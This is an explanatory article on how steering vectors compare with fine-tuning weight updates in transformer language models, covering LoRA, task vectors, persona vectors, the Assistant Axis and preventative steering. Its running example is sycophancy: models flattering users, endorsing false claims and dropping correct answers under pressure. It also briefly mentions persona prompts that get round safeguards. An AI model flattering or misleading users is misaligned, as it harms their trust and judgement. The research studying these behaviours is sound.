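# Steering vectors and the weight updates behind them

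## Activations, weights and the two ways to change a model's behaviour

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while the model runs, to bring out or suppress a trait such as flattery or a cheerful tone. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen examples, can bring out the same trait by altering the model's permanent parameters. Changing the parameters also changes the internal state, in a direction researchers can measure. So it makes sense to ask whether a steering vector and a fine-tune that produce the same trait do the same thing inside the model.

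### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length depends on the model: 1,600 for GPT-2 XL, 12,288 for GPT-3. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads it and adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation, written $h$. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write one layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

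$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention block moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how relevant the tokens up to that point are and adds in a relevance-weighted mixture of their information. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block works on each token separately. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies by a second matrix: $\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$.

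Each block only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any layer equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. This makes steering possible. If someone adds a vector at layer 13, layer 14 receives it as part of the same sum that contains layer 12's output, with nothing to mark where it came from.

The weights are the matrix entries and, here, the constants $b_1$ and $b_2$. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every user and prompt. The model computes activations afresh for each input, and they last only for that run.

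### Editing the activations, editing the weights

To steer a model, one replaces $h$ by

$$h + \alpha v$$

at some layer, where $v$ is the steering vector and the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the trait. The weights stay as they were, so the original model returns as soon as the additions stop. The formula leaves open which layer to use, how large $\alpha$ should be and which tokens get the addition, and these choices matter in practice. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, add the vector at every token after the user's prompt, and found that large multipliers degrade the text.

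Fine-tuning replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + \Delta W$, where $\Delta W$ is the weight update. For an input $x$, the output changes from $Wx$ to $Wx + \Delta W x$. The extra term depends on $x$, so a weight update can act strongly on some inputs and hardly at all on others, while the steering term $\alpha v$ is the same for all inputs.

A full update has as many entries as the model has weights, about 175 billion for GPT-3. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) keeps the original matrix $W$ frozen and writes its update as a product of two smaller matrices, $\Delta W = BA$. If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ much smaller than either $d$ or $k$. For a 12,288 by 12,288 attention matrix in GPT-3, a rank-4 adapter has 98,304 entries, compared with about 151 million in a full update. After training, the product $BA$ can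 be added to $W$, so the adapted model runs no slower than the original.

A rank-1 adapter on a 3 by 3 matrix shows how this works:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad BA = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the input $x = (3, 1, 5)$, $A$ produces the single number $3 - 1 = 2$, and the adapter adds $2B = (4, 0, 2)$. For $(1, 1, 5)$ it adds nothing, and for $(1, 3, 5)$ it adds $(-4, 0, -2)$. The adapter always adds a multiple of $B$, and the input affects only the size and sign of that multiple. If $A$ gave roughly the same number on every input that matters, the adapter would be hard to distinguish from a steering vector, at least at the point where its output is added. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive conditions under which the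 two kinds of edit agree for small changes.

One can also treat the whole weight update as a direction. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and call the result a task vector, $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$. The new model has weights $\theta + \lambda\tau$, where $\lambda$ scales the task vector as $\alpha$ scales a steering vector. In one experiment, fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic comments raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting that task vector from the original model reduced the share to 0.8%, with little loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text. A random vector of the same size left the share at 4.8%.

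Activation addition appeared the following year in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference while the model completed "I hate you because". The completion became a declaration of love. Earlier work had used similar arithmetic on word vectors and in image generators, where moving along one direction made a face smile. Turner and colleagues also sorted earlier methods by where the vector acts and how researchers obtain it. Under "differences after fine-tuning", they put task arithmetic in the column for weights and "N/A" in the column for activations, and the comparison between steering vectors and fine-tunes starts from that gap.

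### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why adding one fixed vector can make a model flattering. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in activation space, so adding $\phi$ to an activation $h$ makes the concept more active, and the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how active it already is. Under the strong version, all concepts work like this; under the weak version, some do.

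The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is false as stated. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect the counterexamples in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, including the days of the week, whose representations form a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak version still stands, partly because it is so hard to refute. Lee and colleagues point out that a linear direction for one concept in one model is poor evidence about another concept or another model, and that the best-known mathematical results cover only the last layer, whereas steering tends to work best in the middle layers. Linearity should therefore be tested for each trait. The evidence is reasonably good for sycophancy, since studies in the survey report a linear direction for it in Claude 3 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B.

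If traits are directions, one needs a way to compare directions. The standard measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. It ignores length. In spaces with many dimensions almost any two random vectors are close to right angles: with 1,600 dimensions the typical cosine is around 0.025 in either direction. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far more than chance, though in everyday terms the angle (about 73 degrees) is wide.

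Cosine similarity can also compare task vectors. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image tasks were nearly orthogonal, with the largest exceptions among similar tasks, such as two that both involve reading digits. A steering vector can't be compared directly with a task vector, because the first has a few thousand entries and the second has billions. Comparing them requires first mapping one into the other's space.

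### One trait by three routes

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, even when they are wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested and traced it partly to human raters, who sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Newer evidence indicates that much of it arises earlier in training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured three open models after each stage and found that training on human preferences raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

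The simplest way to get the trait is to ask for it in a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. When Panickssery and colleagues did this with Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability the model gave the sycophantic option on 50 multiple-choice questions rose from 0.63 to 0.67.

A steering vector can do it without any instruction. Told that people should eat only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B with a sycophancy vector added called it a great idea; with the vector subtracted, it warned about sugar and fat. Yang and colleagues put numbers on the effect with 20 prompts that state misguided beliefs, and had another model score the sycophancy of the answers from 0 to 100. Steering raised the score from 23.0 to 49.5 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3. In OLMo 3 it went from 27.2 to 28.0, which is no effect to speak of, although subtracting the vector did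 lower the score by 11 points. (Persona vectors, which researchers extract by contrasting answers under opposed system prompts, are steering vectors for character traits of this kind.)

The third route is a weight update, as in ordinary training. The stage in which Tülu 3 learns from sample answers raised its agreement with users' opinions from 72.1% to 84.8%, but lowered the rate at which it gave up a correct answer under pressure from 59.0% to 50.9%. The literature counts both behaviours as sycophancy.

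Fine-tuning and steering may not change the same behaviour, even when both target "the same trait". Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on sycophantic multiple-choice answers, and the training did not carry over to open-ended questions. Their steering vector did work on open-ended questions, but on the 13B model's multiple-choice test, adding it lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.60 when it was meant to raise it.

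In the position paper *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering belongs with fine-tuning and prompting in one family of methods for adapting language models. They compare fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape, prompting to changing the starting point and steering to deflecting the path. They assess the methods on eight criteria and rate steering well for specificity, efficiency and reversibility, but find weaker guarantees about its overall effects. They base these ratings on a qualitative reading of earlier work and call them indicative. They define adaptation by function, as any systematic method that reliably changes behaviour to meet a new requirement, and treat the mechanism as secondary. This definition seems right for choosing a tool, but it leaves open whether models made sycophantic by prompting, steering and fine-tuning have anything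 in common internally.

### The prompt shift and the fine-tuning shift

To find out, one can express all three changes as vectors in the residual stream. The steering vector is one already. For the other two, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, give a matching pair of definitions. Take a set of user prompts $x$, a system prompt $s_{\text{trait}}$ that asks for the trait and a neutral one, $s_{\text{neutral}}$. Then, at a chosen layer and token position,

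$$v_{\text{prompt}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{trait}} \oplus x) - h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{neutral}} \oplus x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{ft}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{ft}}(s_{\text{neutral}} \oplus x) - h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{neutral}} \oplus x)\big]$$

where $\oplus$ joins the system prompt to the user's and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over prompts. The first formula gives the prompt shift: the weights stay fixed and the system prompt changes. In the second, the fine-tuning shift, the text stays fixed and the weights change. Both vectors have the length of an activation, so their cosine is well defined, and either can serve as a steering vector.

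The fine-tuning shift averages the differences between fine-tuned and base activations across prompts, which loses information. If a fine-tune moved the activations for half the prompts by a nonzero vector $u$ and the other half by $-u$, the shift would be zero even though every activation had changed. Adila and colleagues use the difference for a single input, $h_{\text{ft}} - h_{\text{base}}$, so adding it to the base activation reproduces the fine-tuned activation exactly.

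Random vectors are also too easy a baseline for these cosines. Blank and colleagues fine-tuned a model on number sequences from a neutrally prompted copy, and the fine-tuned model's shift still had a cosine of about 0.1 with the prompt shifts for various traits, so 0.1 is a better baseline than 0.025.

With these definitions, the question about steering vectors and weight updates splits into three.

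1. **Do the shifts point the same way?** This takes only a cosine, but high values can flatter. At a cosine of 0.9, the part of one vector at right angles to the other still has 44% of its length.
2. **Do they cause the same behaviour?** Any two sets of activations have a difference in means, whether or not the model makes use of it, so this needs an intervention. One adds the fine-tuning shift to the original model and checks whether the trait appears, or takes it out of the fine-tuned model and checks whether the trait goes away.
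3. **Does agreement show where the model encodes the behaviour?** Barez and colleagues warn against a quick yes. Their example is refusal: a single direction can turn it on and off, yet other structures in other layers may also represent it. And a vector added at layer 13 produces no flattery without the later layers, whose weights nobody touched, and which turn it into words.

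## How a direction for a trait is extracted from activations

To compare a fine-tune with a steering vector, one first needs the steering vector. Most researchers get it by subtraction. They collect texts that show a trait and texts that don't, run the model on both sets, record the activations at some layer $\ell$, and take the difference in means:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_\ell(x)$$

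An activation depends on everything in the text, including its topic, its length and whether it flatters anyone. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels in the subtraction. Suppose three pairs of texts, each on its own topic, give the differences (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0). Their mean is (2, 0), which keeps what the differences share and averages out the rest. But if the flattering texts also tend to be longer, the vector will reflect length as well as flattery.

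*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves that the mean of $h^+ - h^-$ is the single vector $v$ that minimises the expected squared error $\mathbb{E}\|h^+ - h^- - v\|^2$, where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are a pair's activations with and without the trait. (Setting the derivative, $2v - 2\,\mathbb{E}[h^+ - h^-]$, to zero gives this mean.) In this sense, it is the best fixed vector to add to activations without the trait to approximate those with it. The theorem doesn't cover how the model behaves after the vector is added, so the vector still has to be tested. Difference in means remains a standard choice. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), for example, reviews several alternatives and then uses it.

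### Answer letters in Llama 2

Turner and colleagues' activation addition used one pair of prompts, so anything peculiar to that pair ended up in the vector. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs and called their method contrastive activation addition. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end with different answer letters. For sycophancy, one of the letters marks the answer that agrees with the user. The prompts differ only in that final token, which is where they recorded the activation.

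The researcher supplies both letters, "A" and "B", so the model never has to flatter anyone. But when Panickssery and colleagues let the model continue from a sycophantic letter, it usually justified the answer, even when it would normally disagree with the user. The activation at the letter therefore presumably contains some of the information the model uses to write that justification.

The activation also encodes the answer letter, A or B. In plots of the activations along the two directions of greatest variation, the points always separated by letter. Separation by behaviour appeared only about a third of the way through the layers, and for refusal in the 7B model it appeared abruptly at layer 10. The letter's contribution cancels only if A and B are the sycophantic answer equally often. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) avoids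 the problem by reordering the options so that both prompts in a pair end in the same letter.

### From a description to a persona vector

The answer-letter method needs a set of multiple-choice questions for every trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (*Persona Vectors*, 2025) replaced the questions with an automated pipeline that needs only the trait's name and a short description. They focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and also ran experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

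1. A language model reads the description and writes five system prompts that ask for the trait, five that ask for its opposite, a list of questions likely to bring it out, and a scoring rubric.
2. The target model answers 20 of the questions under each prompt.
3. A second model, the judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. Answers that didn't follow their system prompt drop out; the usual cutoff is 50.
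4. For each layer, one averages the activations over all tokens of the remaining answers, separately for the two sides, and subtracts.
5. One steers the model with the result on a separate set of 20 questions, and the judge scores the answers again.

| | Answer letters | Persona vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Multiple-choice questions about the trait | Name and description of the trait |
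| What differs within a contrast | The final letter | The system prompt and the answer |
| Source of the answer | The researcher | The model |
| Tokens averaged | The letter | The whole answer |

A persona vector is similar to the prompt shift, except that both the system prompts and the answers differ. It therefore mixes the effect of the instruction with the effect of the flattering text the model has already written.

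The choice of tokens is a convention. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes vectors from the prompt average, the last prompt token and the response average, and uses the response-average vectors in its experiments. The judge's filter matters most when the model follows the prompts badly. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, call the filter crucial for models very early in training, whose answers are often incoherent. The quality of the model that writes the system prompts seems to matter less. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that prompts from a Qwen model with about a billion parameters still gave vectors that outperformed single-pair activation addition on a personality benchmark, by 8.93 to 8.20.

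### Choosing a layer and a strength

Extraction yields one vector per layer but doesn't show which will work. Panickssery and colleagues tested every vector by adding and subtracting it at its own layer and measuring the change on 50 held-out questions. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. An earlier post, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering* (2023), had steered the same 7B chat model successfully at layers 21 to 28 and found little effect between layers 10 and 20, except at layer 15. That post built its vectors from paired sycophantic and non-sycophantic texts and judged the layers partly by reading the outputs. The best layer therefore depends on the method and the test as well as on the trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) followed earlier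 work on persona vectors and used layer 20 for sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination in the 28-layer Qwen model, and layer 16 for both in Llama.

A multiplier of 2 means nothing until one knows how long the vector is and how long the activations are, and activations grow through the layers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore rescale the vector:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + c\,\mu_\ell \frac{v_\ell}{\|v_\ell\|}$$

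Here $\mu_\ell$ is the average length of an activation at that layer, so $c = 0.1$ adds a vector one-tenth as long as a typical activation.

Steering too strongly produces nonsense, so the judge scores coherence separately from the trait. In the 2023 post, sycophancy steering at layer 21 led Llama 2 to call 2 + 2 = 5 "an absolute truth". At layers below 26, multipliers above 50 tended to cause grammatical errors and repeated words. Steering away from sycophancy also occasionally caused factual errors, because the model became more disagreeable generally.

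Different vectors for the same trait can pass the steering test. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors at 17 points during the training of OLMo 3 7B. Because a base model (one trained only to predict text) doesn't follow instructions, they replaced the system prompt with a description of a fictional character. The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. They had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining, but they still brought out the traits in the finished chat model.

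### Many characters at once: the Assistant Axis

A persona vector starts from a named trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead collected many characters and looked for the main differences among them. They used a language model to help draw up 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play each one. Each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge sorted the answers into full, partial and no role-play. Averaging the activations separately over the full and partial answers gave up to two role vectors per role, so each model ended up with between 377 and 463.

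Lu and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that has the most remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The first component had characters like the bard, the ghost and the leviathan at one end, and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant at the other. It ordered the roles similarly in every model, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair. The later components were less similar across models.

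The first component seems to measure how far the current character is from the model's default Assistant. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the two most extreme roles, the default Assistant was 0.03 from the nearer end of the first component, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 for the other nine of the top ten components. A different set of roles might produce a different first component, and Lu and colleagues admit that their set is incomplete. But repeating the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles gave a similar first component, with "conscientious" and "calm" at one end and "flippant" and "bitter" at the other.

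For their interventions they went back to a difference in means, subtracting the average of the fully role-playing vectors from the default Assistant's average activation. The result is the Assistant Axis proper. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, so the angle between the two could be almost 45 degrees. They recommend this method because the first component may not have the same meaning in a new model.

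Steering away from the Assistant made the models more willing to become someone else. Asked where it came from while playing an economist, Qwen normally named its developer; after steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers to prompts that use a persona to get around a model's safeguards. Lu and colleagues also tried a conditional version,

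$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

which leaves the activation alone if its projection onto $v$ is at least $\tau$ and otherwise raises the projection to $\tau$ (taking $v$ to have length 1). Applied to several layers of Qwen and Llama, it cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without hurting performance on four capability benchmarks.

### Where fine-tuning moves the model

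Chen and colleagues used their persona vectors to follow what fine-tuning does to a model's character. They made training sets that induce evil, sycophancy or hallucination, some of which contain nothing overtly of the kind. One consists of mistaken answers to school maths problems, and training on it made the model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to invent facts. For each fine-tuned model they measured how far the activations had moved along a persona vector, which is the projection of the fine-tuning shift onto it:

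$$\frac{v_{\text{ft}} \cdot v}{\|v\|}$$

This movement correlated strongly with the change in the trait, whether or not the data had been meant to teach it.

When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on sycophancy and hallucination data, trait scores rose from 4–34% to 89–100%. But a correlation across training sets can't show that the movement causes the behaviour, because both could result from something else that the training changes.

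The same projection can flag training data before anyone trains on it. For each prompt $x$ in a dataset $D$, one compares the response $y$ in the data with the response $y'$ that the model would have written itself, and averages the difference along the vector:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\big(\bar h(x,y) - \bar h(x,y')\big)\cdot\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean activation over the response. A dataset full of flattery gets a low value if the model already flatters that much, which makes sense, since there is little left for it to learn. Chen and colleagues found that $\Delta P$ predicted trait scores after fine-tuning across their datasets. They also used it to pick individual examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Models fine-tuned on the highest-scoring examples showed more of the trait than models fine-tuned on random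 ones, and the lowest-scoring examples typically had the reverse effect. The pattern held after a language model had removed the examples that openly showed the trait, so the projection catches some data that a reader would pass.

### Adding the vector during training

If a model has acquired a trait through fine-tuning, subtracting the persona vector whenever the model runs can reduce it. Chen and colleagues found that this works but lowers the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They proposed adding the vector *during* fine-tuning and leaving it out afterwards, which they call preventative steering and compare to a vaccine.

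A one-dimensional example shows how adding evil could prevent evil. Let $w$ be the distance by which the weight update moves activations along the trait direction, starting from zero, and suppose that the training data fit best at a total displacement $d > 0$. If the researcher adds a displacement $\epsilon$, the loss is $(w + \epsilon - d)^2$, and gradient descent pushes $w$ in proportion to

$$2(d - \epsilon - w)$$

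Without steering, the initial push is $2d$, towards the trait. At $\epsilon = d$ it is zero, because the added vector already supplies as much of the trait as the data require. At $\epsilon > d$ the push is negative. Training then ends at $w = d - \epsilon$, which is negative, so once the researcher removes the vector, the model has less of the trait than it started with.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, looked for this push in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it trained on evil answers. They measured the cosine between the evil vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations. The cosine averaged 0.0122 without steering and −0.0214 with $\epsilon = 2$, so the push had reversed. The loss was lowest at $\epsilon = 0.75$, and the cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75, much as in the one-dimensional example. After training, the unsteered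 model had moved 5.7 units along the evil vector, and the steered model had moved 7.0 units in the opposite direction. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection.

Relieving the pressure is only part of the explanation. At $\epsilon = 1$ the push along the vector has reversed, yet the trained model scored 63.3 for evil, compared with 91.7 without steering. At $\epsilon = 2$ it scored 33.3, although its activations were below the original model's along the evil vector. In another test, Grant and colleagues deleted the component of the gradient along the vector, at every layer and token, and trained for one epoch with no steering. The model scored 89.6, close to the 90.0 it reached in normal training. The score dropped, to 0.5, only when they forced that component to point away from evil. So the weights can pick up the trait with no direct push along the persona vector, and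 active pressure in the opposite direction seems to protect the model. The cosines above are tiny, so nearly all of the gradient points in other directions.

Sycophancy fits the simple account even less well. Its gradient initially pointed slightly against the sycophancy vector (−0.0013), yet ordinary training still raised the sycophancy score to 94.1. Adding the vector at $\epsilon = 1.5$ reduced that to 56.2. The evil vector also reduced the sycophancy score, to 59.2 at $\epsilon = 5$, while the sycophancy vector at that strength barely reduced the evil score (81.4). The cosine between the two vectors couldn't have predicted this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions.

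In practice, preventative steering does less damage than subtracting the vector later. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which also made it hallucinate more. Either method could return hallucination to its original level. Subtraction reduced accuracy on the new facts from 93% to 37%, while preventative steering reduced it to 79% and MMLU scores held steady.

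MMLU does not measure other changes. As Tang and colleagues increased the strength of the hallucination vector during training from 0 to 3, the share of harmful requests that the 7B Qwen model complied with fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while hallucination fell only to 77.3%. The vector extracted for hallucination affected refusal far more than hallucination. The sycophancy vector had smaller side effects, though results conflicted across the safety benchmarks, and it left sycophancy at between 27.9% and 76.4% in the three models. Tang and colleagues' suppression was weaker than Chen and Arditi's, possibly because they steered one layer instead of all of them.

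The prompts used to extract a vector also affect how well it works. Samyani, Azarbal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, trained Gemma 2B on a maths task that teaches it to agree with the user. A vector extracted from prompts close to the task removed almost all of the sycophancy. A vector from less related prompts did worse than inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the trait to the training prompts.

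### What the average leaves out

Like the fine-tuning shift, an averaged steering vector loses the variation between examples. If $\delta$ is the activation difference for one pair and $v$ is the mean difference, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|\delta\|^2 = \|v\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\delta - v\|^2$$

and the vector keeps only the first term on the right. Take two pairs with differences (4, 0) and (−2, 0). The mean is (1, 0), which is a quarter of what the first pair calls for and points the wrong way for the second. The left side is 10, and the vector accounts for 1 of it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured how well the individual differences line up with their mean, and found that the agreement correlated with every measure of steering success. One can discard inconsistent pairs before averaging, sort the pairs into clusters, or rescale them so that a few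 large differences don't dominate, all of which *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) lists among the common repairs. But the result is still one vector for every input.

Flattering a poem might require a different shift in activations than endorsing a false claim, and a prompt on which the model already flatters might require none. Averaging over all the tokens of an answer also discards where in the answer the trait appears, so an answer that opens with a compliment and then turns critical may have much the same average as one that is mildly agreeable throughout.

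A difference in means can also miss a trait entirely. Suppose a trait is present in activations at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The trait is present when the coordinates have the same sign, but both groups have mean (0, 0), so the steering vector is zero. Nobody has shown that sycophancy is represented this way, and the success of steering is evidence against it, though there are doubts about whether sycophancy has a single direction. Lu and colleagues think it likely that the Assistant persona isn't fully linear either, and that the weights encode some aspects of it that don't appear explicitly in the activations.

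### Training the vector instead

Researchers can also find a steering vector by gradient descent. They freeze the model's weights and train the entries of $v$ until the steered model assigns higher probability to the desired outputs. This is a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a few thousand numbers.

*Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a widely used version, bidirectional preference optimisation (BiPO), on the grounds that averaged differences may not line up with the behaviour one wants. Each training example has a question $q$, a response $r_T$ that shows the trait and a response $r_O$ that shows the opposite. BiPO minimises

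$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(d\beta\log\frac{\pi(r_T\mid A(q)+dv)}{\pi(r_T\mid A(q))} - d\beta\log\frac{\pi(r_O\mid A(q)+dv)}{\pi(r_O\mid A(q))}\right)\right]$$

$A(q)$ stands for the activations at the chosen layer, $\pi$ for the probability that the later layers give a response, and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each fraction compares a response's probability with and without steering. The method sets $d$ to 1 or −1 at random. When $d$ is 1, the loss falls if steering favours $r_T$ over $r_O$. When $d$ is −1, the method subtracts the vector and the loss falls if steering favours $r_O$, so the same vector has to work in both directions. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the steered model may depart from the original. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used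 BiPO, with $\beta = 0.1$, to train 32 vectors that make Llama 3.1 seek or avoid a relationship with the user, and found that the middle layers worked best.

Training a vector takes more compute than averaging activations. Panickssery and colleagues computed an averaged vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, since the model only has to read the examples. Training also requires gradients and more settings to tune, and the resulting vector is harder to interpret, but it can need much less data. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* tests vectors trained on one example, for cases where no large set of contrasting examples exists.

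The evidence on performance favours training, with reservations. In *AxBench* (2025), which tests steering Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts, only one steering method, a trained one, came near prompting. It did so on the 2B model but fell well behind on the 9B model. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, have since outperformed prompting on both models by training the steering to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations, although the 2B model's answers became noticeably less relevant.

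Averaged and trained vectors can produce the same behaviour even when they point in different directions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studies tasks in which a model must learn, for example, that "City 12345" stands for London. Subtracting the activations for the codename from those for "London" gives an averaged vector that works well at early layers. A vector trained for the same task also works well there, but the cosine between the two is very low. Vectors trained from different random starting points also have low cosines with one another, so a low cosine between a steering vector and a fine-tuning shift doesn't prove that they have different effects.

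## When adding a vector is the same as changing the weights

Part of the comparison between steering vectors and weight updates is plain algebra. A linear layer with weight matrix $W$ and bias $c$ (a constant vector that the layer adds to its output) turns an input $x$ into $Wx + c$. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write every edit to such a layer in one formula. With $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ for the strengths of the two changes, the edited layer computes

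$$(W + \lambda\,\Delta W)\,x + (c + \alpha\,\Delta c)$$

so its output has moved by $\lambda\,\Delta W x + \alpha\,\Delta c$. The methods differ in which of these terms they use.

| Edit | Parameters that change | Movement of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | $W$ and $c$ | $\lambda\,\Delta W x + \alpha\,\Delta c$ |
| LoRA | $W$ | $\lambda\,BAx$ |
| Steering vector | $c$ | $\alpha\,\Delta c$ |

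Any edit to a linear layer fits this formula, so the fit is no evidence about how language models work.

If two edits produce identical activations at one layer for every token, all later layers receive the same inputs and the model produces the same text. This holds even though the transformer as a whole isn't linear.

### A constant vector as a bias

The MLP block ends by adding a bias, $b_2$. For any $\alpha$, replacing $b_2$ with $b_2 + \alpha v$ adds $\alpha v$ to every activation that leaves the layer, which is what steering at that layer does.

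Adding a vector is the same as changing a bias only if the vector is added at the same strength at every token, because a bias acts on the system prompt and the user's question as well as on the answer. Panickssery and colleagues add their vectors only after the user's prompt, so a bias cannot reproduce their intervention exactly. A bias also cannot reproduce Lu and colleagues' conditional steering, which leaves an activation unchanged if it is already far enough along the Assistant Axis.

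Adding a vector $v$ to the input of a linear layer is the same as adding a bias $Wv$ to its output, since $W(x + v) = Wx + Wv$. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) uses a similar substitution to rewrite a more flexible kind of steering as a LoRA-style update to the next matrix plus a bias term. That steering depends on the input, so the equivalent update can too, whereas a fine-tuned model uses the same update for every input.

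Adding a fixed vector $v$ by changing the layers that read the residual stream is difficult because every later attention and MLP block reads it. Each block would need its own bias, and the rescaling step before each block would make the required bias depend on the input. It is much simpler to add $v$ to the bias of a layer that writes to the stream.

### Models without biases

Xu and colleagues' formula includes a bias that can absorb a steering vector, but many current models have no bias in the right place. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) are therefore also right when they state, in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights". *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes removing biases as a popular design choice, used in Llama and Gemma, and cites a report that it makes training more stable. Gröger, Wen and Brbić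 (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, list the biases of 18 models. Thirteen have none, and the other five, all from the Qwen2.5 family, have them only inside attention. None of the 18 has a bias at the end of the MLP or of the whole block, where a steering vector would go.

A change to the matrices can't replace the missing bias. Whatever $\Delta W$ is, doubling $x$ doubles $\Delta W x$, so $\Delta W x$ can't equal the same nonzero vector for every input. To store a steering vector in a model without this bias, one has to add a new parameter. One vector for each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B adds only 131,072 numbers to a model with about eight billion.

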